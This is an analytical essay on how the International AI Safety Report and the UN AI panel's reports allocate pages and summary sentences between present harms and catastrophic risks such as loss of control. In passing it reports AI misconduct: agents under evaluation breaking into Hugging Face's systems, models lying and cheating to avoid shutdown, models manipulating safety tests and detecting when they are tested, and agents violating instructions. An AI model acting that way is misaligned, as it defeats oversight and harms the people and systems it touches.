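# How AI risk reports divide their space between present harms and catastrophic risks

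## What AI risk assessments are and how they divide their space

A consensus assessment is a report in which a group of experts jointly sets out what the evidence shows, usually for governments. The best-known series comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body for climate science. Artificial intelligence now has two international assessments of this kind. One is the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of a 2023 summit in Britain. The other comes from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which began work in 2026. Both assessments review existing research and make no policy recommendations.

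AI risk assessments cover some dangers that are already here, such as criminals using AI to defraud people and to make sexual images of people without their consent. They also cover dangers that have not happened and may never happen, such as an engineered pandemic that AI helped to cause. Space in a report is limited, especially in the summary, so the writers have to decide how much to give each danger even if they never set out to compare them.

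### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023 the British government hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where delegates from 29 countries and the European Union agreed to support a report on "frontier AI", the most capable models of the time. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) limits the project to summarising the best existing research on these models' capabilities and risks, to complement the wider work of bodies such as the UN. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the project. An interim version of the report appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

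The procedures in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) gave the Chair, Yoshua Bengio, the final decision on the scope, writers and wording of the interim version and the first full edition. The participating governments and the UN nominated members of an Expert Advisory Panel, which commented on drafts. If the panel could not agree, Bengio settled the matter, and members who still disagreed could have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. The procedures also required the writers to state where experts agree and to explain where and why they disagree. The UK government cited the IPCC as one inspiration for these rules.

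Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a wider group of contributors to the second edition. A team of more than 30 people drafted it and had joint discretion over its content. Outside specialists read early drafts. A combined draft then went to the advisory panel, senior advisers, companies and civil society groups. The panel by then had nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so some reviewers build the systems the report assesses. Reviewers had no vote, and the writers adopted their comments where they thought it appropriate.

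### The UN panel

The UN body is set up differently. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), better known as resolution 79/325, created a panel of 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends candidates after an open call and the General Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from any one country or employer. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The panel must give the UN one summary report a year, plus shorter thematic briefs when it sees a need, and it may not deal with military uses of AI.

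The panel's first members took office in February 2026 and chose Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. In July they published a preliminary report, which they prepared in about three months. They met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The members call the report a broad consensus, and none of them has to endorse every point in it. The United Nations (2026) expects their first comprehensive report in 2027.

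The 40 members of the UN panel come from different disciplines. They have to agree, at least broadly, and each has some reason to want their own subject included. That may be part of why the UN report covers education, agriculture and culture as well as security. Besides Bengio, the two bodies share the computer scientists Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, who sit on the UN panel and were senior advisers to the 2026 safety report.

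### Why governments read the summary

The 2026 safety report runs to more than 150 pages before its references, and its executive summary takes up three. An official who has to brief a minister is likely to read only the summary. When the interim version of the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* came out, its web page offered the full text only in English. The government translated just the executive summary, into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish. A ministry that works in one of those languages more or less had only the summary to read, so it would have seen just one line about a risk that got ten pages in the body and one line in the summary.

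### Present harms, catastrophic risks and the people who study them

A present harm is damage from AI that has already happened and been recorded. Examples from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI include AI-generated child sexual abuse material and deaths linked to sycophantic chatbots, which back up whatever the user believes. A catastrophic risk is a possible outcome of AI that would kill very many people or permanently damage society. Some topics fall under both labels. For instance, criminal groups already use AI in cyberattacks, and a much larger attack of the same type could be a catastrophe.

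Loss of control is a catastrophic risk in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot readily regain it, but expert bodies define it differently. Bengio and colleagues count only scenarios with no clear path to regaining control, and in February 2026 they judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for it. That summer, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN panel made this incident the subject of its first thematic brief. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel speaks of loss of control when people have no reliable way to steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts autonomously. This September definition does not require the situation to last, so an episode that people later ended could qualify. Some loss of control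 may therefore have already occurred by the panel's definition, whereas by the February one it is still a future risk. The panel did not predict severe loss of control, but it also declined to treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable.

Two overlapping groups of researchers supply much of the evidence on these questions. AI ethics researchers focus mainly on present social harms, such as biased hiring software or automated decisions that people cannot appeal. AI safety researchers focus mainly on failures of increasingly capable systems, such as a model that deceives the people who test it. Many people belong to both groups, and many problems concern both. Sycophancy, for example, hurts users today and is also a case of training producing behaviour nobody wanted, the central worry in safety research. The senior advisers to the 2026 safety report included Alondra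 Nelson, a sociologist who has worked on AI and civil rights, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for warnings about loss of control. Ressa, a journalist, fits neither group. Her statement for the launch of the UN report addressed risks to societies, to security and to the human species together, the United Nations reported.

### Five decisions that divide the space

The space that each risk ends up with depends on five decisions, and the earlier ones constrain the later ones.

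The first is scope. The 2025 safety report covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and it has no section on any of those four topics. They gave two reasons: scientific understanding is most limited at the frontier, and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI would look at the broader concerns. The General Assembly kept that panel out of military matters, so the panel treats malicious use of chemical and biological technologies as outside its mandate wherever the military domain is involved. These decisions excluded several present harms from the report and part of a catastrophic risk from the panel's work, and neither required a judgment about how serious the topic was.

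Next, the writers draw up a list of risk categories. The 2026 safety report has eight: AI-generated content and criminal activity, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, reliability, loss of control, labour markets, and human autonomy. Scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual sexual images all fall under the first heading. If the sexual images had their own heading and every heading got equal space, the material now under the first heading would get two-ninths of the space (about 22%) instead of one-eighth (12.5%), with no new evidence.

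The third decision is how many pages each category gets. In the 2026 report, loss of control has about eight pages and labour market impacts about five. Unfamiliar or disputed topics take more explaining, so a longer section does not necessarily mean a more serious risk.

The authors then choose which points go in the summary, and in what order. The UK government listed nine key takeaways from the interim version in 2024. The first covers benefits, the fifth covers disinformation, fraud and scams, and the sixth covers biased decisions. Loss of control appears in the second sentence of the seventh, after labour market disruption. In the 2026 summary, Bengio and colleagues instead gave each of their eight risks one short paragraph. Loss of control and labour markets therefore get about the same space in the summary, although the body gives them eight pages and five pages respectively.

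The last decision is how to word the risks, and above all how to hedge them with terms that signal uncertainty, such as "could", "may" or "experts disagree". In the nine takeaways of 2024, malicious actors "can" use AI for fraud and malfunctioning AI "can" cause harm through biased decisions, although people were already suffering both. Future advances "could" bring labour market disruption, and experts "have different views" on loss of control. A careful reader might see a scale from things that happen to things that might, but a hurried one might see four uncertain risks. The procedures for the interim version required writers to acknowledge disagreement but gave them no fixed vocabulary for showing how large it was or how much evidence supported each side.

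### Implicit weighting and false balance

Neither the summary of the 2026 safety report nor that of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI ranks its risks by importance. Readers may still infer a ranking from how much space each risk gets, where it appears and how firmly it is worded. This implicit weighting can differ from what the authors meant. Bengio and colleagues chose topics for the safety report where uncertainty is high, while the UN panel chose what it considered some of the most pressing opportunities and risks. A reader who concludes from the safety report that bias no longer matters much has therefore mistaken a selection based on uncertainty for a judgement about importance.

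An even division can also mislead. False balance means presenting claims as equally supported when the evidence or expert opinion behind them is unequal. The classic case comes from climate journalism. In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) sampled 636 articles on global warming published in four leading US newspapers between 1988 and 2002. Of the 340 that dealt with its causes, about 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing and the view that natural fluctuations alone could explain the warming, although the IPCC's assessments supported the first.

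The comparison with AI is limited. Those newspapers gave space to rival answers to one question, and the IPCC provided a standard to check them against. Fraud and loss of control are separate risks that can both be real, and experts disagree about loss of control, so a critic has no settled view to check the report against. Giving the two equal space is therefore not false balance in itself, but it would become so if readers came away thinking that the evidence for both was equally strong. Boykoff and Boykoff also point out that new and complex ideas take longer to explain than familiar ones, so strictly equal space favours the familiar.

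If a report doesn't rank risks, does the space it gives each one rank them anyway, and what should determine that space? It could depend on the strength of the evidence, meaning how much good, consistent evidence supports a claim, whatever the size of the harm. It could also depend on severity, meaning how bad an outcome would be if it happened, considered alone or together with its probability. A third option is the rule Bengio's team adopted in 2026, which is to focus on what is least understood. Some would go further and cover present harms and catastrophic risks in separate reports. Sexual deepfakes, which have many recorded victims, would probably get more pages under the first rule and fewer under the other two.

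## How four international reports divided their pages

A contents page is enough to estimate how much space a report gives each risk. Subtracting the page on which a risk's section starts from the page on which the next section starts gives the section's approximate length. In the interim report of May 2024, loss of control starts on page 51 and labour market risks start on page 54, so loss of control has three pages. The sections on individual risks run from page 41 to page 63, a total of 22 pages, so loss of control's space share is three pages out of 22, or 14%.

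The method also works for the full edition of January 2025 and the second edition of February 2026, because both follow the interim report's order: malicious use, then malfunctions, then "systemic" risks, which come from the spread of AI across society rather than from any one model. The UN panel's preliminary report of July 2026 requires a different method because the panel did not arrange it risk by risk.

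### Pages for each risk in the safety reports

The interim report that the UK government published in 2024 has sections on 13 risks. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) covered the same 13 in about four times as many pages. Bengio and colleagues cut the list to eight in 2026. Some section titles changed between editions (for example, "dual use science risks" became "biological and chemical attacks"), so the table uses one name for each risk. Each percentage is a share of that edition's risk pages.

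| Risk | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake content and criminal activity | 1 (5%) | 5 (6%) | 5 (10%) |
| Influence and manipulation | 2 (9%) | 5 (6%) | 7 (14%) |
| Cyberattacks | 1 (5%) | 7 (8%) | 7 (14%) |
| Biological and chemical risks | 2 (9%) | 9 (10%) | 7 (14%) |
| Reliability | 2 (9%) | 4 (5%) | 5 (10%) |
| Bias | 2 (9%) | 8 (9%) | no section |
| Loss of control | 3 (14%) | 10 (11%) | 8 (16%) |
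| Labour market | 3 (14%) | 9 (10%) | 5 (10%) |
| Global AI divide | 1 (5%) | 4 (5%) | no section |
| Market concentration | 1 (5%) | 5 (6%) | no section |
| Environment | 1 (5%) | 11 (13%) | no section |
| Privacy | 1 (5%) | 5 (6%) | no section |
| Copyright | 2 (9%) | 5 (6%) | no section |
| Human autonomy | no section | no section | 7 (14%) |
| All risk pages | 22 | 87 | 51 |

Coverage of the environment changed the most. It got one page in 2024, and Bengio promised in a note at the end of the UK government's interim report that the next edition would go into more detail. In 2025 the environment got 11 pages, more than any other risk, but a year later it had no section. Bias similarly went from two pages to eight and then to none.

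Loss of control went from ten pages in the 2025 edition to eight in 2026, but its share rose from 11% to 16% because six other topics no longer had sections, which cut the total from 87 pages to 51. Among the seven topics with a section in both editions, its share fell slightly, from 20% of 49 pages to 18% of 44.

Other risks also gained share without gaining pages. The section on fake content and criminal activity, which covers fraud and sexual deepfakes, has five pages in both editions, but its share rose from 6% to 10%. The four kinds of malicious use together have 26 pages in both editions, and their share rose from 30% to 51%. A description of the 2026 edition based on page counts would therefore start with criminals, propagandists and hackers, although loss of control is the longest single section by one page.

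### How far to trust the counts

Subtracting page numbers ignores where on a page a section begins. A section counted as three pages could contain from just over two to just under four pages of text, so the true share of loss of control in 2024 lies between about 9% and 18%. Estimates for the longer editions are tighter, at roughly 10% to 13% for 2025 and 14% to 18% for 2026. The share therefore rose between those two editions, but the 2024 figure of 14% is too imprecise to show whether loss of control was more or less prominent then than later.

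The 2024 figure also depends on which pages count as risk pages. The interim report's risk chapter ends with five pages on factors that make several risks worse, such as competition between developers. The 2025 chapter ends with eight pages on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The table leaves out both sections because neither is about a single risk. If they are included, loss of control takes up 11% of the risk pages in both editions, and the apparent fall from 14% disappears.

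Figures and layout also distort the counts. A chart can add half a page without adding an argument, and the three editions fit different numbers of words on a page, so shares are safer to compare than page counts. In an extreme case from the UN panel's report, a section on how unevenly AI's inputs and effects are spread starts and ends on page 18. Subtracting page numbers therefore gives it zero pages, although it has five points, including one on discrimination and one on deepfake pornography. The next section, on the AI divide, gets three pages, and a box with a diagram about how firms adopt AI fills one of them.

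The reports also discuss some risks outside the sections devoted to them. The interim report has three pages on technical approaches to fairness in a later chapter, more than its risk chapter gives to bias. The 2025 edition has six pages on technical methods for privacy, in addition to the five counted in the table. The table therefore understates how much space the reports give to topics with well-developed remedies.

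Many sections mix present and future harms, including those on cyberattacks and labour markets. The labour section, for example, covers both early signs of weaker hiring and mass unemployment that may never come. The contents pages do not separate the two kinds of harm, so page counts give only rough bounds on the space for catastrophic risks. The sections on biological and chemical risks and on loss of control are the two most clearly about catastrophes that have not happened. Together they take up 23% of the risk pages in 2024, 22% in 2025 and 29% in 2026. Adding the whole cyberattack section raises these shares to 27%, 30% and 43%, still less than half in every year.

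### What the 2026 edition dropped

Bengio announced the narrower scope in the foreword to the 2026 edition and described it as the result of extensive consultation. In a footnote on page 9, Bengio and colleagues name four topics that lost their sections: bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. These took up 29 of the 87 risk pages in 2025, or a third. The global AI divide and market concentration also lost their sections, though Bengio and colleagues do not name them in the footnote. All six topics together took up 38 pages, or 44%.

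The report is limited to "emerging risks", but these include present harms. In the executive summary, Bengio and colleagues write that some of these risks are already materialising, with documented harms. The report kept its section on fraud and sexual deepfakes, and its new section on human autonomy is partly about people who already use AI companions, chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner.

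The 2026 edition still covers present harms, but it dropped the sections on bias and privacy. In the key findings of the 2025 edition, Bengio had listed biased outputs and privacy violations as well-established harms, along with scams, unreliable outputs and sexual images made without consent or showing children. The key findings also listed risks for which evidence was only gradually emerging, namely large-scale effects on the labour market, AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. All of these kept their sections in 2026, so the only listed risks to lose theirs were well-established harms.

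The writers stated the change openly, but not in the executive summary or the introduction, where a hurried official would look. The executive summary defines emerging risks but does not list the topics that were covered in the 2025 edition and left out of this one. The introduction has a passage headed "Changes since the 2025 Report", but it covers progress in AI and new features such as forecasts, not the dropped topics. Someone who read only these parts would not learn that the 2025 edition had eight pages on bias.

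### Where loss of control sits in the UN report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI divided its findings into two chapters. One presents eight themes over 12 pages, for instance that AI can erode people's shared sense of reality. The other goes through seven domains over 18 pages:

| Domain | Pages |
|---|---|
| AI science, advances and trajectories | 4 |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | 2 |
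| Economic implications | 1 |
| Security, systems and environment | 3 |
| Human rights, information and democracy | 3 |
| Culture, autonomy and child safety | 2 |
| Management, governance and reliability | 3 |

None of these 15 sections is about loss of control alone, and most cover benefits as well as risks, so there is no share of space to calculate. Loss of control comes up in four places, most fully in the section on AI agents, which are systems that act on their own to reach a goal. It is the first of nine points there and takes up three sentences. The panel says that the risk grows as people give systems more freedom to act, that current oversight cannot cope with models that hide their intentions, and that models can still manipulate the safety tests they are given. Two points later, the panel argues that loss of control is more likely because of the feedback loop created when AI writes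 code at AI developers, where it now reportedly writes 75% of new code.

In an earlier section, on the difficulty of measuring AI, the panel connects loss of control with models that lied and cheated to avoid being shut down. In the domain chapter, the panel lists loss of control under security, alongside bias, deception and sycophancy, and treats all four as cases of AI behaviour departing from human goals. The same three pages also cover cyberattacks, fake media, energy and water use, and electronic waste, and a box about the hacking abilities of recent models takes up more than one of the three. In the governance section, the panel notes that reliable ways of keeping control over highly autonomous systems are underdeveloped.

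The panel used boxes like that one to tell particular stories. One covers deaths linked to sycophantic chatbots, one covers deepfakes in elections, and one covers medical mistranslation, including software that translated the Tigrinya word for smallpox as "syphilis". No box covers loss of control, perhaps partly because recorded harms come with cases to describe, whereas in July 2026 the evidence on loss of control came mostly from laboratories.

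Loss of control is also missing from the panel's list of seven evidence gaps, which includes labour markets, the environment and the malicious use of biology. The list gives only examples, so the omission does not mean the panel considered the question settled. The topics the panel named for its planned thematic briefs included the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance, but not loss of control. It nevertheless became the subject of the first brief, after the break-in by OpenAI's agents that summer.

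In the first lines of its summary, the panel defines its "balanced" analysis as a commitment to evaluating data "without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism". This is a balance between good and bad news about AI. A report that handled the data fairly could meet this standard even if it devoted all of its risk pages to present harms, or all of them to catastrophes.

### Sentences in the four executive summaries

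The summaries of the three safety reports give each risk a short paragraph or bullet point, so the sentences are easy to count. The counts below exclude general introductions and closing updates.

| Risk | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake content and criminal activity | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence and manipulation | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Cyberattacks | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Biological and chemical risks | 4 | 5 | 3 |
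| Reliability | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Bias | 4 | 4 | none |
| Loss of control | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Labour market | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Global AI divide | 3 | 5 | none |
| Market concentration | 2 | 3 | none |
| Environment | 2 | 3 | none |
| Privacy | 3 | 5 | none |
| Copyright | 2 | 4 | none |
| Human autonomy | none | none | 3 |
| All sentences | 39 | 50 | 23 |

Loss of control has 10% of the summary sentences in 2024, 8% in 2025 and 13% in 2026. Each figure is about three points below its share of the pages, but the gap means little because a single sentence in summaries this short is worth between two and four points. The 2025 figure also leaves out passages on what had changed since the interim report. With them included, loss of control has at least six of 62 sentences, or about 10%.

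Longer sections do not get more space in the summaries, and some get less than shorter sections do. In 2025 the environment section had 11 pages and three summary sentences, while the privacy section had five of each. Bias and loss of control each had four summary sentences in both 2024 and 2025.

Each of the three summaries follows the order of its report's risk chapter. Fake content comes first in all three, while loss of control comes seventh of 13 in the first two and sixth of eight in the third. These chapters sort risks by cause rather than by date or certainty, so biological weapons come before chatbots that give bad medical advice. The shorter lists at the front of the first two reports use a different order. In the interim report's highlights, the UK government put biased decisions, scams and privacy violations in the first point, and job losses, biological attacks and loss of control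 in the second. The 2025 key findings also move from established harms to emerging risks.

The 2026 edition has no such list. Its summary follows a page on seven developments since the last report. Two are about the misuse of AI for biological weapons and cyberattacks, and a third is about models that can detect when they are being tested, which could let dangerous capabilities go unnoticed. The page does not mention fraud, deepfakes or jobs. It covers recent developments, and fraud was no longer new, but a reader who starts at the front still reads about biological weapons before scams.

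In the UN summary, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI ordered the risks by time. The section headed "Understanding and managing risks" has 15 sentences in three paragraphs. The first paragraph has six sentences on recorded harms: AI-generated child sexual abuse material, deaths linked to chatbots, misleading content and criminal hacking. In the second, which has seven sentences and begins "Looking ahead", the panel warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing risk may lead to catastrophic outcomes. The last two sentences are about the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries.

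Four of the seven forward-looking sentences are about keeping control of AI systems, although the phrase "loss of control" does not occur in the summary. Those four are 27% of the 15 sentences counted, about twice the share in the 2026 safety report. The comparison somewhat overstates the topic's share, because the 15 exclude the panel's sentences on job losses and inequality, which appear under another heading. Even so, the topic takes up a good part of the summary's discussion of risk, though it has no section of its own.

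The two paragraphs partly overlap. The examples under "Looking ahead" include fraud and disinformation, which already happen, and the panel writes there that AI agents have already violated their instructions. The second paragraph differs mainly in describing harms on a larger scale and with less certain outcomes.

The summary of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* puts recorded harms first, but journalists who worked from the United Nations press release for the launch read about catastrophe first. The first of the release's four statements, from Bengio, warns that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The last, from the UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill, warns about displaced workers and wider inequality. Many governments will have had to rely mainly on the summary, because the report's web page offers it in all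 six official UN languages but the full text only in English and French.

### Ciarán Seoighe's dissent and the 2025 edition

The first formal objection to the series was about tone, which page counts cannot measure. The UK government printed a page headed "Differing views" near the end of the interim report. Both of its entries come from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's member of the Expert Advisory Panel.

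Seoighe's first point was that the report's general tone was too negative. The writers did state that people's decisions would shape the future of AI. But Seoighe worried that the language could make readers think the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that the report would then have less influence on policymakers. Seoighe did not claim that any particular risk was exaggerated, or that too many pages were about catastrophes.

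In the other entry, Seoighe asked for future editions to assess how generative AI affects education, democratic processes and the information people rely on, and to cover regulation that could reduce those risks as well as technical fixes. Seoighe also asked for a discussion of human rights assessments, which examine how a system might affect people's rights before anyone builds or deploys it, and considered their omission significant. The two entries conflict to some extent, because a report with more on damage to democracy and human rights would not obviously be more positive.

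The 2025 edition addressed the complaint about tone, whether or not Seoighe's note was the cause. The interim report had already stated that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable. Bengio and the other contributors went further, writing that uncertainty "can evoke fatalism", which is close to what Seoighe had feared. They gave one of their nine key findings the heading "AI does not happen to us", and added near the front that AI helps people and organisations be more effective most of the time, in most applications. The warnings remained, and the introductory page uses the sentence "The stakes are high" twice.

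The response to Seoighe's other request is harder to judge. The section on manipulating public opinion grew from two pages to five, and the one on bias, which also concerns rights, grew from two to eight. The 2025 contents page lists no section on education or human rights, though either could come up in other sections. On regulation, the writers kept to their rule of not recommending policies. Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 contents page lists "Differing views", but members could record a disagreement in a footnote, so the omission does not prove that everyone was satisfied.

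In 2026 the series moved further from what Seoighe had asked for. Bengio and colleagues left human rights, among other broader concerns, to the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and others. The panel's preliminary report has two sections on human rights, one with particular attention to children. In them, the panel describes human rights impact assessments as an established tool for identifying and reducing AI risks.

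## The case for giving space by strength of evidence

Some critics of AI risk reports think that a scientific report should give long sections to harms that many good studies have documented and short ones to dangers that rest on conjecture. The 2026 safety report did something close to the opposite when it dropped bias and privacy, two well-established harms, and kept loss of control.

The rule draws on objections that AI ethics researchers and campaigners have raised since 2023. Most of them were criticizing summits, press coverage or proposed laws rather than the layout of reports. But their reasons apply fairly easily to reports, because a report's pages also provide only a limited amount of official attention.

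### Objections from 2023 to 2025

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause their largest experiments. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models. The paper's four listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, objected the same week. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. The summary of their position in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, from Gebru's research institute DAIR, attributes the harms to the people and companies that deploy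 automated systems. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative working conditions.

In an editorial that June, the journal *Nature* also urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price and Connelly (2023) quoted that line in their reply, *Nature and the Machines*, and counted the journal among critics who wanted to set aside the question of human extinction or defer it to the distant future.

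On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley Park summit that led to the safety report, more than 100 organisations and individuals wrote to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The date comes from *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (2023), by Connected by Data, the campaign group that coordinated the letter with the Open Rights Group and the TUC, Britain's trade union federation. The signatories, who included Amnesty International and the AI Now Institute, called the summit "overly focused on speculation" about remote risks and named harms that people already suffered: algorithms that fire workers, lenders that profile applicants by postcode, and discredited predictive policing. They also argued that dealing with these harms would lay the foundations for managing future risks.

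Two later texts make a similar case. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions. They take long-term risks seriously but object to the outsized attention given to artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with human-level abilities in most fields. *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), from the Washington think tank Brookings, argues that policymakers and researchers should spend most of their time on more urgent risks.

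The critics disagree about how seriously to take catastrophic risks. In August 2023, Bender and Alex Hanna, of DAIR, dismissed AI's potential to wipe out humanity as imagined, in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. "The Myth of AGI", the title of a June 2025 essay on Bender's University of Washington publication list, suggests they have not softened since. AlgorithmWatch and Brookings dispute only how much attention catastrophic risks get relative to present harms. Giving space by strength of evidence requires only this milder view, since a risk can be real and still have too little evidence behind it to fill a chapter.

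### Conjecture and borrowed authority

Readers of a consensus assessment may give conjecture the same authority as the findings printed beside it. A chapter on fraud and a chapter on loss of control have the same layout, the same kind of references and the same eminent names on the report's cover, so a minister's adviser who finds the first chapter reliable has little reason to trust the second any less. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, warned of science fiction "dressed up as science" soon after the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton began to speak publicly about the dangers of AI.

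Hanna and Bender made the same charge against the research itself. In a passage of their essay that Deccan Herald reprinted, they accused "AI doomers" of citing "junk" and urged policymakers to rely on solid scholarship about actual harms, including social science. Loi and colleagues were more concerned about numbers. Researchers ask experts how likely human-level AI is by some date, and other people then use these personal judgements in calculations as if they were measured frequencies. The result looks rigorous, and AlgorithmWatch thinks its apparent clarity appeals to decision-makers.

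The way the safety reports select their sources gives this argument some support. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, notes that the reports' writers may use work that has not been peer reviewed. They rely on their own judgement of each source's originality, impact and openness about methods, limitations and opposing views. Bommasani contrasts this with public health, where reviewers score evidence before it can inform policy. Without a score, a reader can't easily tell a company's test of its own model from a large field study.

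Still, the problem is as much a failure to label the strength of the evidence as it is too many pages on weakly supported risks. The key findings of the 2025 safety report separated established harms from emerging ones, so readers could tell how far to trust each group without any chapter being shortened. The argument for dividing space by evidence is strongest against reports that don't make this distinction or make it only deep in the text.

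### The claims of recorded victims

The critics also make a moral argument. Someone who has lost a job or a loan to a faulty algorithm needs help now, and a report that describes the problem may lead a government to provide it. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell said that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have". EPIC (2024), a US privacy group, similarly wanted people to ask whom these systems harm, how, and what anyone can do about it.

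Loi and colleagues base the claim on rights. They argue that benefits to others, however many, cannot offset a violation of one person's basic rights. They accept that future people matter but reject calculations in which trillions of possible future lives outweigh every duty to people alive today.

This is a good argument for covering present harms, but it does not quite support giving space by strength of evidence, because many harms go unrecorded. A bank need not tell an applicant that a model lowered their score because of their postcode, so the applicant may never complain and researchers may never count the case. A writer who cared most about present victims would give such people space even if the studies were poor, but one who followed the evidence would not. Both writers would cover sexual deepfakes, which victims can see, but they might treat hidden discrimination differently.

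### Who gains from talk of catastrophe

Many critics think warnings about future catastrophe benefit the companies that cause present harm. Loi and colleagues explain how this could work. A company that warns about superintelligence risks no money in the near term, because it keeps its profits if AI stays controllable, and profits no longer matter if it doesn't. Its safety research also makes it look responsible. Admitting that a current product discriminates, however, could lead to lawsuits and costly changes. EPIC accuses the industry of having tried to shift the discussion from present harms to hypothetical ones. The signatories of the Bletchley letter pointed out that the companies building frontier systems were also trying to shape the rules.

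Whether attention to catastrophe draws attention away from present harms has to be tested by experiment. The argument about motive doesn't show that a warning is false, because a company may gain from a true one. Some warnings also come with demands that would be expensive for the industry. The open letter of March 2023 asked the labs to stop their largest AI experiments, which would have hurt their business far more than funding a research grant. Loi and colleagues have a stronger case where companies propose only more research.

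Companies and their investors can also benefit from demands for evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several such demands. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted governments to keep to existing rules until they understood how much risk AI adds to that of earlier software. Jacob Helberg, a policy adviser, made the same demand about a present harm, saying that there had not been "massive evidence" of discrimination by AI. Others therefore already apply to bias the standard that AI ethics researchers apply to loss of control. The Brookings commentary, which plays down existential risk, also discloses that Meta donates to the institution and states that donations do not influence its findings.

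### How medicine grades evidence

Allocating space by strength of evidence requires a way to measure that strength. The best-known one is GRADE, a system used in medicine to rate how confident reviewers can be that an estimate is close to the truth. More than 100 organisations use it, including the World Health Organization (WHO). *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure for Cochrane, a network that reviews medical research.

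The four grades are high, moderate, low and very low. Reviewers grade each outcome separately, so one treatment can have high-certainty evidence on pain and very low-certainty evidence on survival. Evidence from randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, starts at high. Evidence from observational studies normally starts at low, because the people who got the treatment may already have differed from the others. Reviewers can lower the grade for five reasons, usually by one level each, or by two if the problem is very serious. They can raise it for three other reasons, mostly in observational studies.

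The table applies these eight reasons to AI. The AI examples are hypothetical.

| Reason | Effect on the grade | What it could look like for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Lowers | A study compares firms that use AI with firms that were already different |
| Inconsistency | Lowers | Studies of hiring find large losses in one country and none in another |
| Indirectness | Lowers | Researchers infer what a model would do in the world from a laboratory test |
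| Imprecision | Lowers | So few cases exist that the true rate could be trivial or alarming |
| Publication bias | Lowers | Companies publish the tests their models pass and withhold the rest |
| Large effect | Raises | A system wrongly rejects one group five times as often as another |
| Dose response | Raises | Users' distress increases steadily with hours spent on a chatbot |
| Biases that would hide the effect | Raises | Recorded fraud is high although many victims never report it |

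Case reports, which make up much of the record on AI harms, usually rate very low as evidence. Schünemann and colleagues allow an exception for events that almost never happen without the suspected cause. For example, bowels hardly ever puncture by themselves, so a large series of representative colonoscopy patients is enough to show how often the procedure punctures the bowel, without a comparison group.

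By this reasoning, present harms would not all get high grades. When someone finds a fake sexual image of themselves that an app made, the cause is clear. A death after long conversations with a sycophantic chatbot is harder to grade, because people in distress also die without using one. Such cases are a good reason to investigate, but reviewers would need comparison data to say how many deaths the chatbots caused. Loss of control would probably rate low or very low too. Most of the evidence on it comes from laboratory tests, which are indirect, and one real break-in by AI agents shows that such incidents can happen but not how often they will.

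### From grades to pages

GRADE does not include a step for turning grades into chapter lengths. Suppose the 2026 report had given four units of space to each risk with high-certainty evidence, three to moderate, two to low and one to very low. If two of its eight risks had fallen into each grade, its 51 risk pages would have been divided into about ten pages for each high-certainty risk, eight for moderate, five for low and two and a half for very low. Loss of control, which got eight pages, would have had at most about five if its evidence had been rated low or very low.

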